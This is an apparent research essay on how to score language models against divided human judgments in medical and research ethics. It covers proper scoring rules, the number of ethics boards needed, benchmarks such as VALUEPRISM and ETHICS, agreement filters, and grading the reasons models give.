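Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to represent the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women on survey questions. They compared three ways of collecting each model's answer: having it write out the percentages, having it write a sequence of 30 individual answers, and reading off the probabilities it assigned to each answer as its next word. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to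 change to make two distributions match.

GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated the percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.550 when its next-word probabilities were used. Assuming that every answer was equally common would have given an error of 0.363, so the next-word probabilities were less accurate than a guess made with no knowledge of the group. The gap between stating percentages and writing sequences is partly due to chance, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115. In a simpler test, the prompt gave the models the exact bias of a coin, and their next-word probabilities for heads and tails still didn't match it.

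These models are old, but *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones still vary too little when predicting people's answers and moves in economic games. Across nine tasks, the spread of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 53% of the human spread, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 70%. Centaur-70B, trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93%. Part of the shortfall may come from building the distribution out of predictions for individuals, since sensible best guesses about each person tend to avoid extremes and so understate the variety of the group.

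Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large test on moral questions in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. For each dilemma, they collected as many verdicts from each model as people had given, then compared the shares that called the behaviour acceptable. The GPT models' shares differed from the human shares by 25 percentage points on average. These models did well where people largely agreed, but the difference rose to about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas, where models often kept giving one answer.

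The measure itself produces some of that pattern. A model that always gives the majority answer will be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do, even if it could report the exact split. The test therefore shows that the models' answers did not reproduce the disagreement, but not whether the models could have described it.

Training can make a model copy a distribution more closely. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that the improvement carried over to new questions on the same subject, but that the trained models could lose unrelated abilities, including creative ones. Asking a model to state how the verdicts split does not require this training.

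### Scoring a forecast of the WHEAT split

A tester who asks for the split needs a way to score the answer. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its true estimate. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability of approval and o is 1 if the committee approved and 0 if it refused. Lower is better. If a share q of committees approve, a forecast of f scores on average

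(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the disagreement among the committees, which no forecast can remove.

On WHEAT, q is 0.75. A model that is certain of approval scores 0 on nine committees and 1 on three, for an average of 0.25. A model that predicts 50% scores 0.25 on every committee. The best possible forecast, 75%, averages 0.1875. The certain forecast and the 50% forecast get the same average Brier score here because each is 25 points away from the true share.

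The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual verdict. It is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. A model that assigns refusal zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if even one committee refuses.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q. It takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and measures how far each one is from it:

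JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all possible verdicts, of P × log(P/M). With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Forecast that a committee will approve | Average Brier score | Average log score | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the 9 to 3 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
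| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.029 |
| 100% | 0.25 | Infinite | 0.138 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is not a proper scoring rule when the tester has only a few verdicts. Suppose the true approval rate is 75% and the tester scores forecasts against one committee at a time. An accurate forecast of 75% gets an average divergence of 0.241, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% gets a better score, 0.228. The problem shrinks as the number of committees grows, but with a dozen or fewer the Brier score is safer.

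None of this works if the tester asks for one verdict and checks whether it matches a board's. On WHEAT, a model that always answers "favourable" matches a randomly chosen committee 75% of the time, while a model that answers in the same proportions as the committees matches only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A match rate therefore penalises distributional pluralism, even when the model reproduces the boards' proportions exactly.

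### How other fields score disagreement

Language researchers have scored models against annotators' disagreement for several years in the Learning With Disagreements competitions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which used four datasets of judgments about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Systems predicted the share of annotators who would give each answer in one task, and each annotator's answer in the other.

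Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the three best systems on the first task all predicted each annotator's answers and then added up the results. A tester could do the same with boards by giving a model each board's past verdicts and asking how that board would decide. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the method works for people the system has never seen, and most boards would be new to the model.

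The organisers replaced cross-entropy, the log score averaged over the annotators' answers, with distances that are always 0 for a perfect prediction, including Manhattan distance and, for answers on a scale, Wasserstein distance. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the misplaced answers have to move along the scale.

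The Wasserstein distance suits research ethics committees because a provisional opinion falls between a favourable and an unfavourable one. In ShED 19, the English exercise on a herbal medicine trial, 60% of committees gave a provisional opinion and 40% an unfavourable one. A model that predicts 100% provisional and a model that predicts 60% provisional and 40% favourable both have a Manhattan distance of 0.8 from that result. Their Wasserstein distances are 0.4 and 0.8, which is more sensible, since the second model predicted favourable opinions in place of all the unfavourable ones.

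Manhattan distance also favors exaggerated forecasts when there are few judges. If the true approval rate is 75% and the tester has one committee's verdict, a forecast of 75% misses by 37.5 points on average, while a forecast of 100% misses by 25. Most items in the competition had a handful of annotators, so this could affect its rankings slightly. The effect could be larger with boards, because some cases will have only two or three verdicts.

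### A baseline for forecasts

Scoring against the distribution also addresses the problem of the program that scored so well against the majority labels by always answering "provisional". The 18 applications that three English committees reviewed are useful for checking this. With more than two possible verdicts, the Brier score adds the squared errors for all of them, so its values are twice as large as in the two-outcome version.

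| Forecaster | Average Brier score over the 54 verdicts |
|---|---|
| Always certain of "provisional" | 0.44 |
| Gives the overall frequency of each verdict every time | 0.37 |
| Gives the actual split on each application | 0.19 |

The second forecaster uses only the overall share of provisional verdicts, about 78%, and has no information about any particular application. It beats the constant answer only because it expresses uncertainty. A model therefore has to score below 0.37 to show that it can tell contentious applications from routine ones. No model should be expected to reach 0.19, because the forecaster with that score already has the three verdicts it is predicting.

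*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows why a tester should separately measure whether a model recognises which items divide people. Kohli trained language models on sentences that 100 people had each judged. Some models learned from the full split of opinion, and others from majority labels with the same amount of uncertainty added to every item. The best of the second group came fairly close to the first in matching the human distributions overall. But their uncertainty tracked human disagreement much less well, with a correlation of at most 0.49, compared with 0.64 for models that had learned from the full split. A cautious model can therefore look well calibrated even when its uncertainty is a poor guide to which items people disagree about.

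### How many boards a distribution needs

Twelve committees give only a rough idea of how committees in general would divide. If they were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the true approval rate would run from about 47% to 91%. The trial might split committees evenly or be close to uncontroversial.

| Boards, of which 75% approve | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 12 | 47% to 91% |
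| 24 | 55% to 88% |
| 72 | 64% to 84% |
| 288 | 70% to 80% |

A tester who wants to estimate the share to within about ten points therefore needs around 70 boards for each case. England had 67 research ethics committees when Trace and Kolstoe described the system. If the tester only wants to know about those 67, a random sample of 35 would be enough, because it would cover more than half of them. That is still nearly twice the size of a typical ShED exercise.

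Fewer boards are enough if the aim is to compare models over many cases. Suppose the tester scores each forecast by its squared distance from the observed share. With n boards, sampling error raises the expected score by q(1 − q)/n, or about 0.016 for a case like WHEAT with twelve boards. The increase is the same for every model, so it doesn't favour any of them, and the random part averages out over many cases. If the number of reviews is limited, the tester will usually learn more about a model from many cases with a few boards each than from a few cases with many boards.

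Kohli's results support the same conclusion. Training models on the answers of about ten people per item gave most of the improvement in matching the human distributions that came from using all 100. Recognising which items divide people took 20 to 50 people per item. Those numbers come from thousands of short sentences, and Kohli does not expect them to hold exactly elsewhere. But a tester checking whether a model can spot contentious cases should probably plan for more than the twelve boards that reviewed WHEAT.

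### VALUEPRISM

The most detailed comparison of models with a divided medical panel is VALUEPRISM, from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). It uses 50 clinical dilemmas written for the study, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures are disproportionate. The respondent must choose between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care.

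GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited nearly half of the rest. Each recommendation carries hidden tags that show whether it promotes, violates or does not affect each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly).

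Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered all 50 cases in an online survey. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. Typical disagreement was equivalent to an 18-to-7 split. These figures don't measure how often physicians disagree at work, because the team designed the cases to be balanced and threw out those with an obvious answer.

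In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the same cases through twelve models ten times each, with the sampling temperature at 1.0 so that answers could vary. The typical model still gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The correlation between how much a model's answers varied and how much the physicians disagreed averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

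That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives the same answer every time in most cases has almost no variation to correlate with anything. It does show that none of the models was distributionally pluralistic. However, VALUEPRISM did not ask the models how physicians would divide, so it can't show whether they could predict this. Their written explanations suggest that they recognized both sides, since they mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, with both recommendations counted equally.

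Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly repeated their answers even when the wording changed. When the team reran the original text, 3% of answers differed from the model's usual one. Paraphrasing the value-laden sentences kept the average below 9%, even when the team aimed to change every word. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for instance by having a patient prefer the other treatment, raised it to 23%. The models responded to the change in values, though about three quarters of their answers stayed the same.

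Removing the instruction to choose made little difference either. The ten models still available for this check recommended one of the two options in about 99% of their responses.

#### Value profiles

Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each respondent gave to the four values. They scored a tag as +1 if a recommendation promotes a value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it, and subtracted the second recommendation's score from the first's to get a difference Δ for each value. They then fitted weights w to the respondent's choices with the equation

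log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

and converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100. The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the profile of all 25 physicians together.

| Respondent | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | n/a |
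| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
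| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 0.141 |

Individual physicians also differed from the group, and 95% of their divergences were below 0.147. Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 exceeded that limit. Ten of the twelve models, including these four, gave autonomy far less weight than the physicians did, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek Chat came somewhat closer. The models' profiles differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did.

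The exact percentages are sensitive to how the cases are tagged. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time. With the new tags, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The models' distances from the physicians were more stable, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large still the closest and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still the furthest away. Another statistical method identified the same four outliers, along with four more models that were probably outside the physicians' range.

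Chandak and colleagues reran the test on one newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. It was more repetitive than GPT-5.2, giving near-identical answers in 92% of cases, up from 80%. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. Its weight on autonomy was roughly double GPT-5.2's, just inside the physicians' range. One version's profile therefore doesn't reliably predict the next version's.

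For a tester interested in ethics boards, the biggest limitation is the panel, which was made up of physicians who were recruited mainly through academic medical centres and answered alone. A board can discuss a case, ask for more information or propose a compromise, but these physicians, like the consultants in the 1993 survey, could not. Another concern is that GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, helped draft and tag the cases.

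### Whether an adviser should imitate a crowd

A model that matched the committees' distribution of verdicts exactly would refuse one in four identical copies of the WHEAT application. No committee decides that way, and each of the nine that approved the trial did so because its members thought it acceptable. An applicant the model refused could fairly complain that the refusal depended on a random draw. This is the main objection to distributional pluralism as a standard for a single adviser, and it seems right for verdicts.

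Random variation would not help users see the disagreement either. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that no single user sees the spread of a model's answers across all its users. Someone who asks about WHEAT once gets one verdict, and nothing suggests to them that another user got the opposite.

On the other side, Chandak and colleagues reasonably worry that one widely used model may give everyone the same advice, whereas patients can seek a second opinion from a doctor with different priorities. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, an earlier abstract of their study, calls this a "deployment monoculture". Making each model answer at random would vary the advice, but each patient would still get a single, unexplained recommendation.

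The better reply to the objection is that an adviser can give its own verdict and also report the split. A model might recommend approving WHEAT and add that about a quarter of committees would refuse because parents must opt out rather than opt in. This is more useful to the applicant than a firm answer alone or a random one. The tester can grade the reported share with the Brier score, and the model can still give the same recommendation every time.

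Models can at least attempt to forecast a split. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) treats what is right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide as separate questions. The models' predictions of whether people would report someone ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order as human annotators did, with correlations above 0.90. But the predicted rates were off by 23 percentage points on average, which is too inaccurate for forecasting a split. A forecast that far off on WHEAT would have a Brier score of about 0.24, hardly better than saying 50%.

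A forecast also avoids a weakness of majority labels, which count a model's answer as an error whenever it is better than the majority's. A model's own verdict can agree with the three committees that refused WHEAT, and the model can still forecast 75% approval without losing marks. However, the forecast tests knowledge of ethics boards more than moral judgment. A model could learn from published minutes that opt-out consent worries some committees, and predict their refusals accurately, without being able to tell whether the worry is justified.

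## The case for scoring only where boards converge

A tester who wants to grade moral judgment, rather than knowledge of how boards behave, could score only the cases on which boards agree. If the boards worked independently, a verdict they all reached is unlikely to be an accident, so a model that contradicts it has probably misjudged a clear case.

Suppose again that three independent boards choose between two verdicts and each is right 70% of the time. They are all right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single board. Dropping the split cases removes seven in eight of the wrong labels, but also 63% of the cases. The objection that a model can't surpass its labels also matters less here, because a wise model would rarely need to contradict labels this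 accurate.

Models can still get cases wrong when people agree on them. The five physicians in Mugu's study of patient autonomy agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.77, yet Gemini 1.5 matched their majority on only half of the cases. A score that low is hard to attribute to reasonable disagreement.

### Agreement filters in moral benchmarks

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues used this approach to build ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Online workers wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. The team kept justice, duties and short commonsense examples if at least four of five workers agreed. For virtues, all three workers had to agree.

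The longer commonsense examples came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. The team kept posts with at least 100 votes where 95% or more of the voters agreed, and balanced the two labels. They set aside about 1,000 posts that split the voters almost evenly, to check whether models were less certain about these. Three models were, but only slightly. Given one contentious post and one clear one, they were less certain about the contentious one 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

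In 2020 the best model averaged 71% on the main test, although in three of the five areas it scored only when it got a whole group of related examples right. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) scored single items in the same five areas. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the human majority on 88% or 89% of them, so items like these now barely distinguish the leading models.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) kept the contested cases but reported them separately. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better, and 680 high-ambiguity ones. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidates for the low-ambiguity set. The team removed duplicates, and three annotators voted on whether one action was clearly preferable. The high-ambiguity scenarios had no such vote. The team wrote 100 by hand, had a model produce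 2,000 more, and removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios. The only evidence that these scenarios are ambiguous is therefore the team's opinion, which is weaker than a measured split.

Most of the 28 models in the survey chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 and a few others usually had a preference even then, choosing the same action about 80% of the time. The clear scenarios did expose some failures, with at least seven models strongly preferring to fake a foul in basketball, deal cards from the bottom of the deck or take a shortcut in a marathon. But many of the clear scenarios are extremely easy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which still uses the survey, gives the example of a surgeon who can either follow procedure to save the patient or make a critical mistake.

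Benchmarks in medical ethics have relied more on expert review than on counting votes. For *MedEthicEval*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,120 queries that each contained a clear breach of medical ethics, and medical experts cut these to 236 over two rounds. They put dilemmas with a clear priority and dilemmas without one into separate sets of 100 each. The six models they tested failed to notice any problem in 22% to 31% of their responses to the breaches. All six did worst when the query prompted them to focus on the benefits of an unethical decision. A case that is clear to experts can therefore still be hard for a model if the wording hides what is wrong.

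*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used two precautions that evaluators working with ethics board verdicts could copy. The study kept pairs of scenarios on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then repeated the analysis using only the pairs on which all five agreed. It also set a minimum number of pairs for each category in advance, with reserve pairs in case the filter removed too many, and had to use the reserve once.

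### How often boards agree by chance

Research ethics committees also agree simply because they give one particular verdict most of the time. In the study by Angell and colleagues, three committees were unanimous on 11 of 18 applications, and ten of those 11 verdicts were "provisional". A program that always answers "provisional" scores 91% on these convergent cases. It scores 88% on all the cases with a majority verdict, so scoring only the convergent cases makes this problem slightly worse.

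Now imagine that the committees never read the files and drew their verdicts at random, at the overall rates in the study. Of the 54 verdicts, 42 were provisional, 9 unfavourable, 2 outside remit and 1 favourable. Three random draws would all match with probability

(42/54)³ + (9/54)³ + (2/54)³ + (1/54)³ = 0.475

That is about 8.6 of the 18 applications, compared with the actual 11. Random committees would be unanimous on 11 or more about 18% of the time.

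The ten provisional labels may well be right, but the agreement behind them adds little reason to trust them, since committees deciding at random would have produced about 8.5 such cases. All three committees also refused Application 2. Committees deciding at random would all refuse only one application in 216, so this refusal is much better evidence of a clear case than any of the unanimous provisional verdicts.

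Having more boards review each case would help, but the number that must agree has to rise too. The table below assumes that every board gives a provisional verdict 78% of the time, regardless of the case it reviews. The last column shows how many boards must agree on "provisional" for fewer than 5% of cases to reach that level of agreement by chance.

| Boards reviewing | Chance that all say "provisional" | Number that must agree |
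|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | Even 3 is too few |
| 5 | 28% | Even 5 is too few |
| 12 | 4.9% | 12 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 19 |
| 40 | 0.004% | 36 |

The four-out-of-five rule from ETHICS would be far too lenient here, because 69% of cases would pass by chance. Requiring all 40 boards to agree would be too strict, since one careless board could exclude a clear case. The agreement required also depends on the verdict, because two boards that each refuse one application in six will both refuse a given application by chance less than 3% of the time.

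A tester therefore needs a balanced set, with enough convergent refusals and approvals to set against the provisional verdicts. Convergent refusals are hard to find. If one application in 18 draws three refusals, as in the English study, 50 such cases would take about 900 applications and 2,700 reviews. Some boards rarely refuse. The committee in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* considered 138 applications over five years, approved 76 at once, gave 59 provisional approval, asked for three to be reconsidered and rejected none. It would take fewer reviews to start from applications that one board has already refused and send them to others, though the first refusal should not count towards the agreement.

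Every board scores 100% on cases chosen because all the boards agreed, so a fair human score again requires leaving one board out. In the English study, when two committees agreed, the third matched them 85% of the time. A model that scores 85% on cases chosen by two boards may therefore be no worse than a real committee.

### When boards share a mistake

The 93% accuracy at the start of this section holds only if the boards are independent. In the earlier example of boards that share a file, three boards that agree are right only 80% of the time, and adding more boards cannot raise this.

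Medical exam questions have known answers, so they can show how large this effect can be. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI-generated answers per question were unanimous on 55% to 59% of questions in three standard test sets, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, the answers were unanimous on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Ethics boards are more varied than repeated answers from AI models, so their shared errors are probably less common. Still, unanimity was least reliable on the hardest questions, where a tester would most like to rely on it.

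Consultation makes agreement even less informative. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) compared models' votes on medical questions before and after they consulted one another. Both unanimous answers and unanimous errors became more common. Disagreement's score as a predictor of wrong answers fell from 65 to 54, on a scale where 50 is chance. Discussion within a board is part of reaching a verdict, but the tester should collect each board's verdict before it hears from the others. If a regulator has trained its boards to agree on a type of case, their convergence may reflect only the training.

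A tester can also check how well a unanimous verdict stands up to a challenge. *Unanimously Wrong* asked models the same questions again with evidence against the agreed answer, and 14% to 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without giving them evidence, changed no answers. A tester could similarly send some of the convergent cases back to the ethics boards with the best available argument against the verdict, and keep those on which the boards still agree.

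### The easy cases that remain

Keeping only the unanimous cases changes what the test measures, even if every remaining label is right. The English committees were unanimous on only two of the five studies that intervened in patients' care. They also agreed less often on applications from experienced applicants (four of eight) than from newcomers (seven of ten). The numbers are small, but a test built from the unanimous cases would leave out most of the studies that intervene in care.

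Scoring only where boards converge works less well for the exercises with many boards. None of the five described earlier produced a unanimous verdict, and a rule requiring four-fifths of the boards to agree would keep only the Australian application whose consent form did not mention future research. That would remove most of the difficult applications that make these exercises interesting.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues warned that success on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. They contrasted emergency surgery on an unconscious adult with months of painful intensive care for a child. They had in mind Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare genetic disease, whose parents and hospital went to court in 2017 over whether he should have experimental treatment. A model might follow the rule "treat whenever treatment could prolong life" or "treat when the likely benefit outweighs the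 suffering". Both rules lead to the same answer about the surgery, so that case can't show which one the model follows, but they may well lead to opposite answers about Charlie Gard.

Some evidence suggests that models and people disagree more as cases get harder. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed with physicians on 94% of the services where the physicians had a strong consensus and on 21% of those where the consensus was moderate. The study compared how often each group rated a service highly, so the 21% shows that the models did not reproduce the division among physicians, not that they gave bad advice. Hard cases still matter because, as Russo and colleagues point out, people probably depend most on moral advice in grey areas, since they already know the answers to easy questions.

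Demaree-Cotton and colleagues consider the reply that a case like Charlie Gard's may have no clear right answer. A system could then explain which considerations support stopping treatment and which support continuing it. The explanation would help a family or a committee, but a test with one label per case can't grade it.

Cases on which boards converge can also help test a model on the cases between them. The tester could start with the emergency operation, then gradually lower the chance of recovery and lengthen the suffering until every board would stop treatment. The boards supply labels only for the two ends, and the tester need not decide where between them the model should change its recommendation. But if the recommendation changes back and forth as the prospects steadily worsen, the model is judging the cases inconsistently.

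### Accepting any verdict that some board gave

A more lenient rule keeps all the cases and marks a model wrong only if it gives a verdict that no board gave. This fits the common view that a hard case can have several reasonable answers but not unlimited ones.

The rule is useless as a measure of skill, because a program that always answers "provisional" passes on 17 of the 18 English applications, failing only on application 2. The rule does catch some bad answers, since a program that always refuses passes only six times and one that always approves passes once.

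The strictness of this scoring rule varies widely from case to case. Fifteen committees reviewed the trial of Chinese herbal medicine and none approved it, so a model that approves it outright fails. In the end, some committees approved WHEAT and others refused it, so a model passes with either answer. Six Australian boards gave all three possible verdicts between them on one application, so no verdict a model gives on it can fail.

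Accepting more answers also raises scores without any change in the model. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with an expert panel on breast cancer. The models and the panel agreed on the first choice for 54% to 64% of the questions. Agreement rose to 77% to 89% when the top two choices counted and questions with only two options were left out.

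The rule may reject a reasonable answer when there are few boards and accept an eccentric one when there are many. If none of three randomly chosen boards gave a particular verdict, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of all boards that would give it is 63%. With fifteen boards, the limit is 18%. But a verdict that one board in ten would give has a 27% chance of appearing among three boards and an 88% chance among twenty. A tester with twenty boards should probably accept a verdict only if at least two of them gave it.

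With that adjustment, the rule sets a minimum standard that any acceptable model should meet. A model earns no credit for meeting it, but one that repeatedly approves studies no board would approve needs a closer look, whatever its other scores. The range of physicians' value profiles in the study by Chandak and colleagues served as a similar minimum standard. It flagged four models without requiring anyone to decide which physician had the right priorities.

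## The case for scoring reasons instead of verdicts

None of the scoring rules so far takes account of why a model gives its verdict. Suppose one model refuses the WHEAT trial because babies are enrolled unless their parents opt out, which is why three committees refused it. Another refuses the trial because it misreads the file and believes that stopping milk feeds during a transfusion is an untested treatment. Both get the same mark. A tester who scores reasons can tell these models apart, even when the boards disagree on the verdict.

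### Reasonableness in place of ground truth

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds for moving away from single right answers. It starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's claim that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, and argues that ground truth, a correct answer to check a model against, is unavailable for most of them, apart from extreme cases. A tester who still wants one answer has to combine people's judgments. There is no settled way to choose a method for doing so, and the results can contradict each other, as majority labels can.

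They would rather ask a model to be reasonable, which is what people in a pluralistic society ask of one another. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, judges morally similar cases consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the model's judgments with a reference answer, 28 test whether its judgments are consistent, and 10 test whether its verdicts are reasonable. Some papers do more than one. The researchers also found 27 papers that assess the quality of a model's reasoning, but none that checks whether the reasons a model gives actually led to its verdict.

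The argument is stronger against single labels than against answer keys in general. When reasonable people disagree about a question, a tester will struggle to establish the right answer, but the question may still have one. A tester who scores reasons also still needs a key, because somebody has to decide which verdicts fall outside the acceptable range and which reasons are adequate. Reasonable people may disagree about that too, so it matters whether boards can supply a better key for reasons than they do for verdicts.

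Snoswell and colleagues also criticise nearly all the papers for giving the model a short scenario that already highlights what matters, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for it. This is a reason to use material from boards, because an application to a research ethics committee is a long file in which nobody has marked the problems, so the model has to find them.

### The same verdict on different grounds

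*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared models with people on both their verdicts and their reasons. The leading models usually matched the human majority's verdict. The study used 500 items, 100 from each of the five areas of the ETHICS dataset. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models. In three of the areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. When they judged an everyday action to be wrong, for example, they could pick any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

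In one item, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth on the grounds that the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models apparently responded to the theft without accounting for the fact that it has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll. The same thing happened with other excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

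The study measured the overlap between two respondents' principles by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. Where respondents could choose only one reason, the study used the share of items on which two respondents chose the same reason.

| Type of reason | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
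|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why a claim of justice fails or succeeds | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A person and a model overlap less than two people do, but in every row their overlap is between 83% and 89% of that between two people. The annotators agreed on 88% of final verdicts but shared well under half of their principles. So matching verdicts can rest on different reasons, as argued in the study, but this is nearly as true of two people as of a person and a model. If a tester used one annotator's principles as the answer key, the other annotators would score badly. The five annotators also came from similar Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group might have overlapped even less.

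### PrinciplismQA

Clinical ethics already has a published answer key for scoring reasons. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around the same four principles as VALUEPRISM, with 2,182 multiple-choice questions drawn from textbooks and 1,466 open-ended clinical cases. In one case, discharging a patient and restraining them are both clinically defensible. Answers earn credit for recognising the conflict between autonomy and the patient's welfare and for comparing the options.

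The open-ended cases come from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, which publishes them with expert commentaries. Language models extracted candidate key points from each commentary, and a panel of four physicians and eight medical postgraduates reviewed and corrected them. Most cases have three to eight points. Another language model then marks each answer, giving one mark for each point the answer fully covers and half a mark for each point it partly covers. An answer that fully covers two of four points and partly covers another would score 62.5%.

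OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 81% on the open-ended cases and 74% on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 scored 71% on the open-ended cases, and the small open model Gemma 3 27B scored 40%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of the 24 models scored lower on the cases than on the multiple-choice questions, and Hong and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge of ethics is better than their ability to apply it. That comparison is shaky because choosing the right option is a different task from anticipating every point in a commentary.

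They also report that models are weakest on beneficence, especially in the open-ended cases, but their figures show the weakness in the multiple-choice questions. The model o3 scored 67% on multiple-choice questions about beneficence, its lowest score for any principle, and 82% on open-ended cases involving beneficence, its highest.

The automatic marking seems fairly good. Three clinical experts independently marked 480 answers, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The automatic marks agreed with the experts' average at 0.71. An average of three experts' marks is less noisy than one expert's and therefore easier to agree with, so a fourth expert as reliable as the others should reach about 0.75. The 0.71 figure therefore does not support Hong and colleagues' claim that the system slightly surpasses the experts.

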